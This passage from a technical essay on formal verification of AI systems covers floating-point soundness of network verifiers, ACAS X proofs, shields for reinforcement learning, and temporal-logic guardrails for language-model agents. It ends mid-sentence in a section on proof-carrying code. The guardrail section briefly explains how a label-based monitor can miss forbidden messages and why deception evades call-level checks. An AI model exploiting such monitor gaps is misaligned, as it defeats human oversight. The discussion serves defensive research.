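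Rounding also complicates the judging. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the conditions to within a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, the function f from the earlier sections never exceeds 0.5, so the specification f ≤ 0.50005 is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input x = 0.5 would count as a violation.

In 2026, the organisers required the input of every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted range. They then ran the network on that input themselves, with fixed versions of the software. If the output violated the specification exactly, the counterexample was valid and any tool that had claimed a proof received a penalty. If the output violated it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample got full points, but the organisers didn't penalise tools that had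 claimed a proof.

Ladner and colleagues call this rule a compromise. Their reference program also rounds, so its output may differ from exact arithmetic in borderline cases. The rule makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle whether a specification applies to the ideal network or the program.

### What the remedies cost

Conservative rounding is the most established remedy. The verifier rounds down whenever it calculates a lower bound and up whenever it calculates an upper bound, so the resulting range always contains the exact value. This makes the range slightly wider, so the verifier may return "unknown" a little more often. PyRAT's developers say that the tool is sound in this sense on ordinary processors.

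This protects the proof about the ideal network, but it protects the running program only if the verifier adds numbers in the same order and with the same precision as the program. In the sum with 512 ones, every step is exact when adding from left to right, so even a careful verifier obtains a range containing only 512 and misses the 0. To cover every order, the verifier would have to find the one that gives the most extreme result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that no fast method exists for this in general.

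Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a margin, for instance by verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify a rounding error by any factor. Using exact arithmetic throughout the verifier would remove its own rounding errors, but it would be slow, and the result would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered exact arithmetic.

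They consider restricting the network's numbers more promising. If all the values passed between layers are multiples of one step and all the weights are multiples of another, every exact sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. As long as the accumulated rounding error stays below half of that product, the program can recover the exact sum by rounding to the nearest multiple, so the order of addition no longer matters. However, the designer has to train a network that works well with coarser numbers, and in 2020 there had been relatively little research on making such networks robust.

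One can also verify the code that will run. General software verifiers already handle floating-point arithmetic in C programs, so Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the pieces, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. About one verdict in five was therefore wrong, which makes these tools less trustworthy than the neural network verifiers whose weakness they were supposed to fix. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh hardly helped.

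Most of the tools improved markedly between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark. But the standard file format for exchanging networks leaves out many details of how a network will run, so engineers would also have to specify the library, the processor, the precision and the order of operations. Changing any of these later could invalidate the proof.

The most thorough remedy for bugs in a verifier is to have it output evidence that can be checked independently. A counterexample is such evidence, since anyone can run the network on it. To show that no counterexample exists, the verifier must output a proof that a small, separate program can check, as in a proof assistant.

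The earlier proof that f ≤ 0.6 split the range at x = 0, and only the case x ≥ 0 needs an argument. There f = x − 2a₂, where a₂ is the second neuron's output. Adding the bounds a₂ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ x − 0.5 gives 2a₂ ≥ x − 0.5, so f ≤ 0.5. The written proof needs to state only where to split and which inequalities to add. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole range and that the additions are correct. Because the checker doesn't have to search, it can be short enough for people to inspect. A bug in the verifier can then no longer cause a false "proved".

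However, the proof grows with the number of cases. Reluplex split more than a thousand times per network for a single property of ACAS Xu, and every case needs its own list of inequalities. The verifier has to record all of these as it runs. The checker has to calculate exactly or round conservatively, because otherwise rounding errors could lead it to accept a false property. The proof also applies only to the ideal network unless its rules describe the arithmetic of the running program. Ladner and colleagues cite three papers on generating such proofs, published between 2022 and 2026, and list requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal.

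## Does a proof about one component make an autonomous system safe?

A proof about a neural network covers only the network, which is one of several components in an aircraft or a car. The 2015 priorities expressed the hope that guarantees about components would combine into a guarantee about the whole system.

### Two robots and a message

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, give a small example of how this can work. One robot searches a disaster area for survivors, and another lifts the rubble off them. The researchers checked each robot's program separately with a model checker, which explores every possible run of a program. They let the sensor readings and incoming messages vary freely, and established two facts:

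- If the searcher believes it has found a person, it eventually sends the lifter a message.
- If the lifter receives such a message, it eventually believes that the person is free.

These facts don't combine yet, because a message could get lost. Dennis and colleagues therefore assumed that every message sent arrives, which let them conclude that whenever the searcher believes it has found a person, the lifter will eventually believe that the person is free.

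This chaining of guarantees is called assume-guarantee reasoning, and any needed guarantee that no component provides becomes an assumption about the environment. The method can save a lot of work because checking two programs with 1,000 states each involves 2,000 states if they are checked separately, but may involve a million combinations if they are checked together.

However, the conclusion is only about what the lifter believes. This lifter infers from having moved some rubble that the person is free. Dennis and colleagues also considered a more careful lifter, which keeps working until its sensors detect that the area is clear. Since the sensors might never detect this, they could prove only that this robot will eventually either intend to free the person or believe the person is free.

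### Correct decisions, false beliefs

The 2015 priorities suggested proving that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, and Dennis and colleagues had already worked out a way to do so. They intentionally focused on belief, proving that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. This requires no detailed model of the world, but they did not try to prove that nothing bad ever happens.

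For a search robot on a grid of nine squares, they proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that it will find the person, they needed three more assumptions: the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, the robot is always where it believes it is, and the person stays still. If the person can move, the conclusion no longer follows, because the person may always be in a different square from the robot.

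This approach makes its assumptions explicit, so users can question them, whereas a detailed simulation of the world may hide similar assumptions in its code. But Dennis and colleagues accept that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". For example, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian and drives on has not deliberately made an unsafe choice.

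The method also needs a program that stores its beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. A trained network doesn't store these explicitly, so the method suits a system in which a conventional program makes the decisions and a network supplies at most some of that program's beliefs.

### A proof about aircraft in motion

In the robot example, the reasoning runs in one direction, from the searcher to the lifter. A collision avoidance system works in a loop, because its advice changes the aircraft's path and the new path changes its next advice. It is also a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions such as "climb".

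André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon built KeYmaera X to prove theorems about hybrid systems. Fulton and his co-authors (2015) separated the kernel, about 1,700 lines of code that alone determine whether a proof is valid, from the much larger code that searches for proofs. Because of this separation, an error in the search code cannot produce a false theorem.

The group's best-known subject is ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for large aircraft. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, whereas ACAS Xu advises turns. Both aim to prevent near mid-air collisions, which for ACAS X means two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

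ACAS X chooses its advice from a table that divides possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many for a direct proof. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) instead works out a safe region for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory in any permitted way will avoid a near collision.

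Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same height, closing at 1,000 feet per second, and the system advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. If the pilot reacts at once and accelerates to that rate at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft climbs 100 feet in about 5.55 seconds. The advice is therefore safe only if the intruder starts more than about 5,550 + 500 = 6,050 feet away. If the pilot flies level for five seconds first, the distance grows to 11,050 feet.

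*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) writes the resulting theorem in a compact form, which looks like this with the symbols slightly simplified:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

Here init stands for some simple starting conditions, and L means that the encounter lies in the safe region of the current advisory. The part in square brackets describes one round of the loop. The system either issues a new advisory that passes the test L or leaves the old one in place (skip). The pilot then chooses an acceleration that complies with the current advisory, and both aircraft move. The star allows any number of rounds, and nocol means there is no near collision. To avoid circular reasoning about the loop, the proof shows that if L holds at the start of a round, it still holds at the end.

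The theorem assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at a constant vertical speed. It also assumes that the pilot starts to comply within five seconds of most advisories, or three seconds of a strengthened one, and accelerates at no less than a stated rate. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions on the aircraft's paths weaken the guarantee. In the head-on example, if the intruder starts climbing at the same rate, the gap never reaches 100 feet and no starting distance is safe.

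The theorem also covers a system that tests every new advisory against L, whereas the real ACAS X consults its table and some additional rules. Jeannin and colleagues compared a core component of ACAS X with the safe regions and found cases in which its advice conflicted with the theorem. Such advice is not always wrong, because a later advisory may still correct it, and the researchers verified more permissive regions to allow for this. They showed where ACAS X's advice is safe in their model and gave its developers specific cases to examine, but they did not prove the whole system safe.

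*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) later removed the most restrictive assumption. It treats an encounter as a game in which the intruder can change course, even in the most harmful way. It proves that the other pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision under certain conditions, including limits on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre. Without such limits the theorem would be false, because a pilot can't be sure of escaping a more agile aircraft.

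The original ACAS X proof predates the Future of Life Institute's grant to Platzer. Revathi Kumar reports that Platzer's group spent the first year of the grant making such proofs quicker to write. The group released the source code of KeYmaera X and added tactics, which are reusable steps for building proofs. It tried some of them on parts of the ACAS X proof. It also developed a way to record proofs explicitly, as a step towards certificates that other software could check. The group planned to build models of AI-based controllers in the second year.

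KeYmaera X also offers some protection against false assumptions. *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* describes ModelPlex, a method that derives simple arithmetic checks from a proved model. A running system can apply these checks to its sensor readings and control outputs to see whether its behaviour still fits the model. For the car in the earlier braking example, one check would be whether braking reduces its speed by 5 metres per second every second. On ice, this check would fail almost immediately, but the car might already be too close to the obstacle to stop.

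### The ACAS Xu networks in flight

The Reluplex proofs covered single pieces of advice from the ACAS Xu networks, not the closed loop. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tested whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids collisions. They used the 45 networks that researchers had trained to replace the table of an early prototype, so their results don't show that the table itself, or a later version of the system, has the same faults.

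The analysis makes the problem easier for the networks by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. A system that fails under these conditions can't be safe in general.

Their method relies on two ideas. One is quantization, which here means rounding the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, so a computer can simply run it on each one, whatever its size or design. The other idea is to start from the collisions and work backwards:

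1. Divide all the possible near collisions into small cells. With a coarse grid, there are 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the advisory in force.
3. Run the networks on the grid points there, and keep only the places where they would really have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no places remain, in which case the cell is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

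If step 4 leads back to such a distant starting point, the rounded system has an unsafe encounter. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft missed each other, they made the grid finer and tried again.

The researchers had hoped to prove the system safe, but with the original networks they usually found a near collision in less than a minute. They describe four encounters in detail.

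| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | Final distance (feet) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 309 | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. |
| 114 | 1,100 | 254 | The aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back. |
| 964 | 1,198 | 499 | The aircraft were also converging in height, and the system kept advising right turns until the end. |
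| 111 | 390 | under 500 | The advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. |

The second encounter is the most worrying because the starting positions and speeds imply that the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if the system had done nothing.

In the fourth encounter, the advice switched just as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft. The network receives the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so at that point the angle jumps from one end of the range to the other, even though the aircraft have hardly moved. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the near collision.

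The properties proved with Reluplex did not rule out these encounters, partly because the properties apply only within limited ranges. The property about an intruder straight ahead, for example, applies only when both aircraft are fast and less than 1,800 feet apart. In the second encounter, the intruder approached a slow aircraft from behind, and the first bad turn began when the two were more than 54,000 feet apart.

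Wider ranges would not have solved the problem, because a property of a single output can't express whether a turn will work. In the first encounter, the network would have satisfied a rule requiring it to advise a turn as soon as an intruder comes into range. Whether the turn helps depends on the speeds of both aircraft and on the advice the networks give over the following minute.

Random simulation also missed the more extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters at equal height and another 150 million in which the aircraft were converging in height. Each batch of 1.5 million had an average of 17 near collisions at equal height, but 0.07 when the heights were converging. In the converging cases that failed, the aircraft using the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a failure at 964. The simulated encounters were spread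 evenly over all speeds and angles, so the failure rates are a poor guide to real air traffic.

Bak and Tran did prove that the system with rounded inputs is safe when the aircraft using it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It does not extend to the original networks, which may give different advice for inputs that fall between the rounded values. It also checks for near collisions only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet between checks, so one could pass right through a danger zone 1,000 feet across without being detected. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

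### Certificates for every state

A different way to prove closed-loop safety is to find a function that acts as a certificate. The braking car shows how this works. Let d be its distance from the obstacle in metres and v its speed in metres per second, and suppose that the brakes respond immediately. Define

B(d, v) = v²/10 − d.

The term v²/10 is the distance the car needs to stop when it slows by 5 metres per second every second, so B is at most zero whenever the car still has room to stop. B proves the car safe if three conditions hold:

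- B is at most zero in every permitted starting state.
- B is above zero in every crash, when d is negative.
- From any state where B is at most zero, the controller never lets B rise above zero.

B satisfies the second condition because v²/10 can't be negative. Full braking shortens the stopping distance and the remaining distance by the same amount, so B stays constant. A controller that brakes fully when B reaches zero therefore satisfies the third condition, and the car never crashes.

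When the controller is a neural network, people usually can't write down such a function, so they train a second network to serve as B. Training doesn't guarantee that the conditions hold, so a neural network verifier has to check them over the whole state space, which is much more demanding than checking local robustness. A single exception can invalidate the argument, because the system might reach that state and leave the safe set.

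The simple controllers in the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues come with such certificates. They have two to six state dimensions and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, which shows the current scale of systems with these certificates. An ACAS Xu encounter at equal height has only five dimensions, but each ACAS Xu network is more than three times as large as these controllers, and the system switches between several networks.

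The problem grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A grid with 100 values per dimension has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six. A verifier can check large regions at once, but it still has to cover the whole space. The certificate is valid only for the equations of motion used in the proof.

### From the sky to the street

Collision avoidance is unusually well suited to proof. A few numbers describe an encounter, the physics is well understood, and the requirement is short. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) used driving as their main example and identified five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling a system that learns, generating suitable training and test data, and making verification scale.

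They thought that in rush-hour traffic it might be impossible even to list the features of the environment that matter. Engineers usually handle this by assuming the environment can do anything, but then the verifier reports many failures that could never happen. Models of human drivers have to be learned from data, so they are uncertain too. If the car keeps learning, a proof about its current network may not apply once the network changes.

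Seshia and colleagues proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole system and leaving the learned component without an exact specification. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write, and Bak and Tran's study shows why the behaviour of the whole system is the right thing to specify. But proving that a car keeps its distance still requires showing, or assuming, that its network detects the objects.

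Seshia and colleagues suggested looking for assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that the car can monitor while driving, but they had managed this only in simple cases. A car can check its own braking fairly easily, but it can't easily check whether it has overlooked a pedestrian, because it would be checking with the same sensors that may have failed.

### Proof as evidence for certification

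Developers of conventional aircraft software have an established way to use proof in certification. In 2011, the standards organisation RTCA published DO-333, a supplement to its software guidance that lets them replace some tests with formal analysis if they justify the method and its assumptions. The guidance also calls for tracing code back to requirements, which is hard to do for the individual weights of a trained network.

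Dennis and colleagues point out that certification calls for verifying the program that will run, whereas tools for hybrid systems usually verify a model of it. Bak and Tran suggest that their rounded controller could suit certification because it behaves like a large lookup table, so an examiner could check every case without understanding the network. Rounding usually makes a controller perform slightly worse, and developers would have to eliminate the unsafe encounters before certification. The examiner would also need evidence from flights and pilots that the assumptions hold, including those about how quickly aircraft respond to the advice and how often intruders change course.

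## Can a reinforcement learner be held to a formal rule?

The proofs about aircraft and cars concern controllers that do not change. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. By trial and error, it learns a policy, a way of choosing actions that tends to earn a high total reward.

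A reinforcement learner's policy changes during training, so a proof about the current policy may not cover later ones. The actions the agent tries along the way can also do damage. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to impose a formal rule on an agent while it learns.

### Rules about sequences of events

Most of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying programs. An LTL formula combines statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is recharging", with operators for time. G means "always", F means "eventually" and X means "at the next step". The symbols ¬ and ∧ mean "not" and "and".

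| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G ¬unsafe | The agent never enters the unsafe state. |
| F goal | The agent eventually reaches the goal. |
| G F recharge | The agent always eventually recharges, however often it has done so before. |
| F G up | From some moment on, the pendulum stays up. |
| a ∧ X a | Statement a is true now and at the next step. |

If an agent breaks the first rule, it does so at a definite moment and cannot undo the violation later. Such rules are safety properties. By contrast, no finite record can show that an agent has broken the rule "always eventually recharge", because it might still recharge later.

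### Turning a rule into a reward

One approach is to translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state according to what happens at each step. For "fetch coffee, then go to the office", the states could be "no coffee yet", "has coffee" and "done". The agent receives a reward when the automaton reaches "done". A reward based only on the agent's location couldn't express this task, because reaching the office counts only after fetching the coffee. The automaton's state records whether the agent has fetched the coffee, and once that state is part of what the agent observes, ordinary learning methods work again.

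Translating a rule into rewards can change it, however. Suppose the rule is "always eventually recharge" and the agent earns 1 for each recharge. Suppose also that each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, a common practice called discounting. Recharging at each of the first ten steps and never again is worth about 6.5, while recharging once every ten steps forever is worth only about 1.5. If these were the only two options, the agent would learn the first, which breaks the rule.

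In *Reward Machines* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues let people write the automaton directly and gave the learning program access to its structure. In their simulated office, the agent earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee, but the attempt ends without a reward if the agent steps on a decoration and breaks it. After every move, the program also works out what the reward would have been in each of the automaton's other states. An agent that enters the office without coffee earns nothing, but the program can still use that move to learn the way to the office.

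With this method, the algorithm learned the best solutions to four office tasks much faster than without it. In another test, a simulated running robot earned a reward for each lap between two points. With the method, it averaged nine laps per attempt by the end of training, whereas the standard algorithm was still no better than chance after 30 million steps.

These rewards discourage breaking decorations but can't prevent it, so an agent trained around real vases might have to break some before it learns to avoid them. Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried adding small rewards for progress, which don't prevent breakage during training either. With these, the agent receives 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has any coffee, but the best policy stays the same because wandering around forever would earn the same discounted total.

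### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a component that blocks actions that could violate the rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield before training from a safety property and a simplified model of the agent's environment. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. The idea is close to the partial programs mentioned in the 2015 priorities.

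Consider an agent on a row of cells numbered 0 to 4, where cell 4 is a drop and the rule is G ¬drop. The action "left" moves the agent one cell, unless it is in cell 0, where it stays put. The action "right" moves it one or two cells, and the agent can't control which. Moving past cell 4 also counts as falling.

The shield's program works backwards from the drop:

1. Mark cell 4 as lost.
2. Mark any cell where every action might lead to a lost cell, and repeat until there are no more. Here there are none, because "left" is safe even in cell 3.
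3. In the remaining cells, block every action that might lead to a lost cell.

| Cell | "Left" leads to | "Right" may lead to | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 or 2 | allows both |
| 1 | 0 | 2 or 3 | allows both |
| 2 | 1 | 3 or 4 | blocks "right" |
| 3 | 2 | 4 or beyond | blocks "right" |

The shield has to block "right" in cell 2 because it might move the agent two cells, even though moving one cell would be harmless. If cell 3 were so icy that either action there might end in the drop, step 2 would mark cell 3 as lost too, and the shield would also have to block "right" in cell 1. Similarly, a shield for a car has to make it brake well before a cliff, while it can still stop.

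An agent that starts in an unmarked cell can only move to other unmarked cells, so it never falls. This argument doesn't depend on how the agent learns or what it has learned so far. Alshiekh and colleagues proved the general result. They also proved that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in the model.

Now suppose the model is wrong and "right" sometimes moves the agent three cells. The shield still allows "right" in cell 1, where a three-cell move makes the agent fall. If one in a thousand moves goes three cells, an agent that moves right from cell 1 a hundred times has about a 10% chance of falling. The theorem is still true, but its assumption about the environment is false. A shield computed from the correct model would allow "right" only in cell 0.

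In their calculation, Alshiekh and colleagues count any departure from the model as a success for the shield, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. They call the need for a model the main downside of their approach but consider it unavoidable, since without one there is no way to know which actions are unsafe.

The model can be quite rough. In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank and tries to save energy. The model includes only the ranges of flow, 1 to 2 litres per second in when the valve is open and 0 to 1 litre per second out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The shield doesn't need information about how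 the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn.

They tested shields in four simulated settings:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions without hitting walls or a moving opponent. Only the agents without a shield incurred penalties.
- A simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, and with one it never crashed.
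- In the video game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and was not allowed to surface without a rescued diver while it had enough oxygen. The shield prevented all violations and left the agent's performance unchanged.
- In the water tank, agents with and without a shield both found the best policy, but those with a shield found it sooner.

Computing a shield took two seconds or less in the settings with reported times. All the rules were short, though, and involved only a few facts about the surroundings. A shield that corrects the agent's choices also has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the blocked actions. Research on shields continues, for example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

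### A rule derived from a proof about motion

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) takes the rule from a proof in KeYmaera X, the tool for hybrid systems. Such a proof usually covers a controller that leaves some choices open, such as one that may accelerate whenever there is enough room. The proof shows that every permitted choice is safe, but not which is best, so the agent learns to choose among them.

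ModelPlex, which derives checks from a proved model, provides one check on the agent's actions and another on its latest movement. As long as the movement fits the equations of motion, the agent may take only actions proved safe. Once it doesn't, the agent may try any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. The safety theorem therefore applies only if the equations describe the surroundings accurately.

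They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car, and ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting situations.

| Training steps | Method | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Followed properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | With proof | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Without | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 100,000 | With proof | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Without | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

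The proof eliminated crashes, but even after 100,000 steps the learner lost the car ahead in 96% of cases. A car that keeps dropping back satisfies the rule against collisions, and nothing in the proof requires it to keep up. The learning algorithm was very basic, so these figures are weak evidence of what a better one could achieve under the same restrictions.

Fulton and Platzer then violated the assumption by shifting the car's relative position at random in 5% of steps. The theorem guarantees nothing in this case, but the restrictions still helped. After 100,000 training steps, the policy learned with the proof crashed from 5 starting situations, compared with 10,561 for the policy learned without it.

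As with the braking car on ice, the check on movement may detect an error too late. On the row of cells, if the first three-cell move started from cell 1, the check would detect the error only as the agent fell. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes updating the equations, the controller and the proof together, so that a corrected model comes with a new guarantee.

The work was partly a product of the 2015 grants, since Fulton and Platzer credit the Future of Life Institute's programme.

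### What finite experience cannot guarantee

Without a model, an agent has to learn from experience alone how to satisfy a formula. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that for most formulas no finite amount of experience can guarantee success.

The "probably approximately correct" standard, applied to policies, requires that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy satisfies the formula with a probability within ε of the best achievable. The number of trials may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown transition probabilities. A learner can meet this standard for a formula in every environment only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. This condition rules out "never enter the unsafe state",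 "eventually reach the goal" and "always eventually recharge", but allows a ∧ X a, which says that a holds now and at the next step.

The reason is easiest to see with two buttons. Each press of one button opens a door to safety with probability p, and each press of the other opens a trapdoor with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. An agent that knows which button is which can keep pressing the right one and is certain to get out eventually. An agent that has pressed N times in training without any result can only guess. Its chance of choosing wrongly is then ½(1 − p)ᴺ, and keeping this below δ requires

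N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

For δ = 5%, this means 22 presses if p is one in ten, about 2,300 if it is one in a thousand, and about 2.3 million if it is one in a million. Since p could always be smaller, no number chosen in advance is enough. The same calculation applies to the rule "never fall through the trapdoor".

Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms in environments of this kind. The smaller they made p, the more training the algorithms needed to succeed 90% of the time.

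Shields don't contradict this result, because they get their information about what can happen from the model. The theorem shows why someone has to supply that information. On the row of cells, no number of trials could rule out sufficiently rare three-cell moves.

Yang and colleagues sorted the ways around the limit into groups. The methods they cite were published before the theorem, which explains what each one gives up:

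- **A time limit.** "Reach safety within 100 presses" can be learned. If p is one in a million, even the right button succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts, so choosing the wrong one costs very little.
- **Knowledge of the surroundings.** Brázdil and colleagues (2014) assume a known minimum for the probabilities. If p is at least one in a thousand, about 2,300 presses are enough in the button example.
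- **A relaxed formula.** Several algorithms pursue a softened objective that approaches the original formula as a setting, such as the discount, approaches its limit. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the softened objective can be learned at any fixed setting. As the recharging example shows, however, the best policy for a softened objective may break the original rule.
- **A best effort.** The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues (2019) returns the best ε it could establish in the time available. This can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

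### Formal rules for language-model agents

Researchers also apply similar methods to language models that operate software or robots. They usually enforce the rule while the trained model is running, much like a shield applied after training.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Pappas, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system to protect robots that follow plans written by a language model. People supply general safety rules. A second language model, which malicious users can't reach, applies these rules to the robot's current surroundings and writes temporal-logic constraints. For example, "avoid humans" becomes a set of statements about particular objects and zones, as the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) explains. A conventional algorithm then changes the plan as little as possible to satisfy the constraints.

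Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), checks the agent's actions as it works. A rule for a shop's agent might be that it never issues a refund before verifying the customer's identity. In LTL, with U for "until" and ∨ for "or", this is

G ¬refund ∨ (¬refund U verified).

Under the first part, a customer whose identity the agent never verifies must never get a refund. Agent-C translates its rules into logical formulas, and at each step a solver checks whether the agent's next move is compatible with them.

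*AgentSpec* (2025) uses simpler rules, each with a triggering event, a condition and a response. The response can be asking the user for confirmation, taking a different action, or having a language model examine the situation. The last option leaves the decision to the kind of system the rule was supposed to control.

| Guard and measure | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard: unsafe plans carried out under attack | over 92% | below 3% |
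| Agent-C: compliance, open-weight models | 37.79% | 100% |
| Agent-C: compliance, closed models | 80.56% | 100% |
| AgentSpec: compliance, open-weight models | 37.79% | 82.27% |

The figure for AgentSpec comes from Agent-C's developers, who had an interest in the comparison. Their own score of 100% is less surprising than it looks, because Agent-C allows only actions that satisfy the same rules the test checks. The score shows that the enforcement works, but not that the rules are the right ones. RoboGuard's figure is more informative about unforeseen trouble, because its tests included attacks designed to make the robot misbehave.

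### Who writes the rule, and who supplies its symbols?

In all of these systems, people decide what the rule should prohibit, even if a program later turns the rule into a formula. *Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (2025) objects that LTL methods require someone to list every safety condition in advance. That is feasible for a water tank, but a household robot will meet hazards that nobody listed. Likewise, the refund rule wouldn't stop an agent from sending a customer's address to a stranger.

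The symbols in a formula also need a connection to the world. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this connection the labelling function. At each step, it determines which statements are true, such as "the agent has coffee". A simulator can supply the labels without error. In Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need instruments for this, and a car would need a network to recognise pedestrians. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) proposes separate safety specifications for vision systems, but writing one raises the old difficulty of defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

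For text, the obvious labeller is another language model. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) uses one and describes the labelling as critical to the approach's success. The paper also tested how well language models judge rules about time, using seven patterns in three versions: informal wording, precise wording, and precise wording with the LTL formula. None reliably improved accuracy. It therefore seems safer to have the language model label single events and have a conventional program evaluate the formula.

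Even then, the guarantee covers only the labels. If the labeller misses one forbidden message in a hundred, an agent that tries to send 500 such messages will almost certainly get some through, although the monitor will record perfect compliance. Refunds are easier to control than deception because the agent has to call a particular function to issue a refund, which software can detect exactly, while no function call marks a deception.

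## Can every change a self-improving system makes be required to carry a proof?

A shield checks an agent's actions, so it can stay the same while the agent learns. A system that rewrites its own program may need a new proof for every version. One way to enforce this is to install only versions that come with a valid proof. Researchers worked out how to do this in the 1990s for running code written by strangers.

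### How proof-carrying code works

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, considered an operating-system kernel that lets applications install small programs inside it for speed. A mistake in one of these programs could corrupt the whole machine. Checking every step while the program runs makes it slower. A digital signature costs nothing at that stage, but it shows only who supplied the code, not whether the code is safe. Their alternative, proof-carrying code, works as follows:

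1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It contains a procedure for computing a logical condition from any program, the rules of proof that the recipient accepts, and a statement of what will be true when the program starts.
2. The producer writes a program and uses the procedure to compute its condition. If the condition is true, the program cannot violate the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of the condition and delivers it with the code.
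4. The recipient computes the condition again from the delivered code and checks the proof against it. If the proof is valid, the program can run without further checks.

In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and, 8 bytes after it, a data word. A user's program may read both parts of its own entry, but may write the data only if the tag is not zero. When the program starts, r is the address of the tag. The program should add one to the data if the tag permits it. It calculates a = r + 8, reads the data at r + 8, and reads the tag at a − 8. If the tag is zero, it stops. Otherwise it writes the new data at a.

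The procedure works backwards from the end of the program. The last step requires that a be writable. Because of the test before it, this is necessary only if the tag is not zero. The two reading steps require that a − 8 and r + 8 be readable. Replacing a by r + 8 gives the condition for the whole program:

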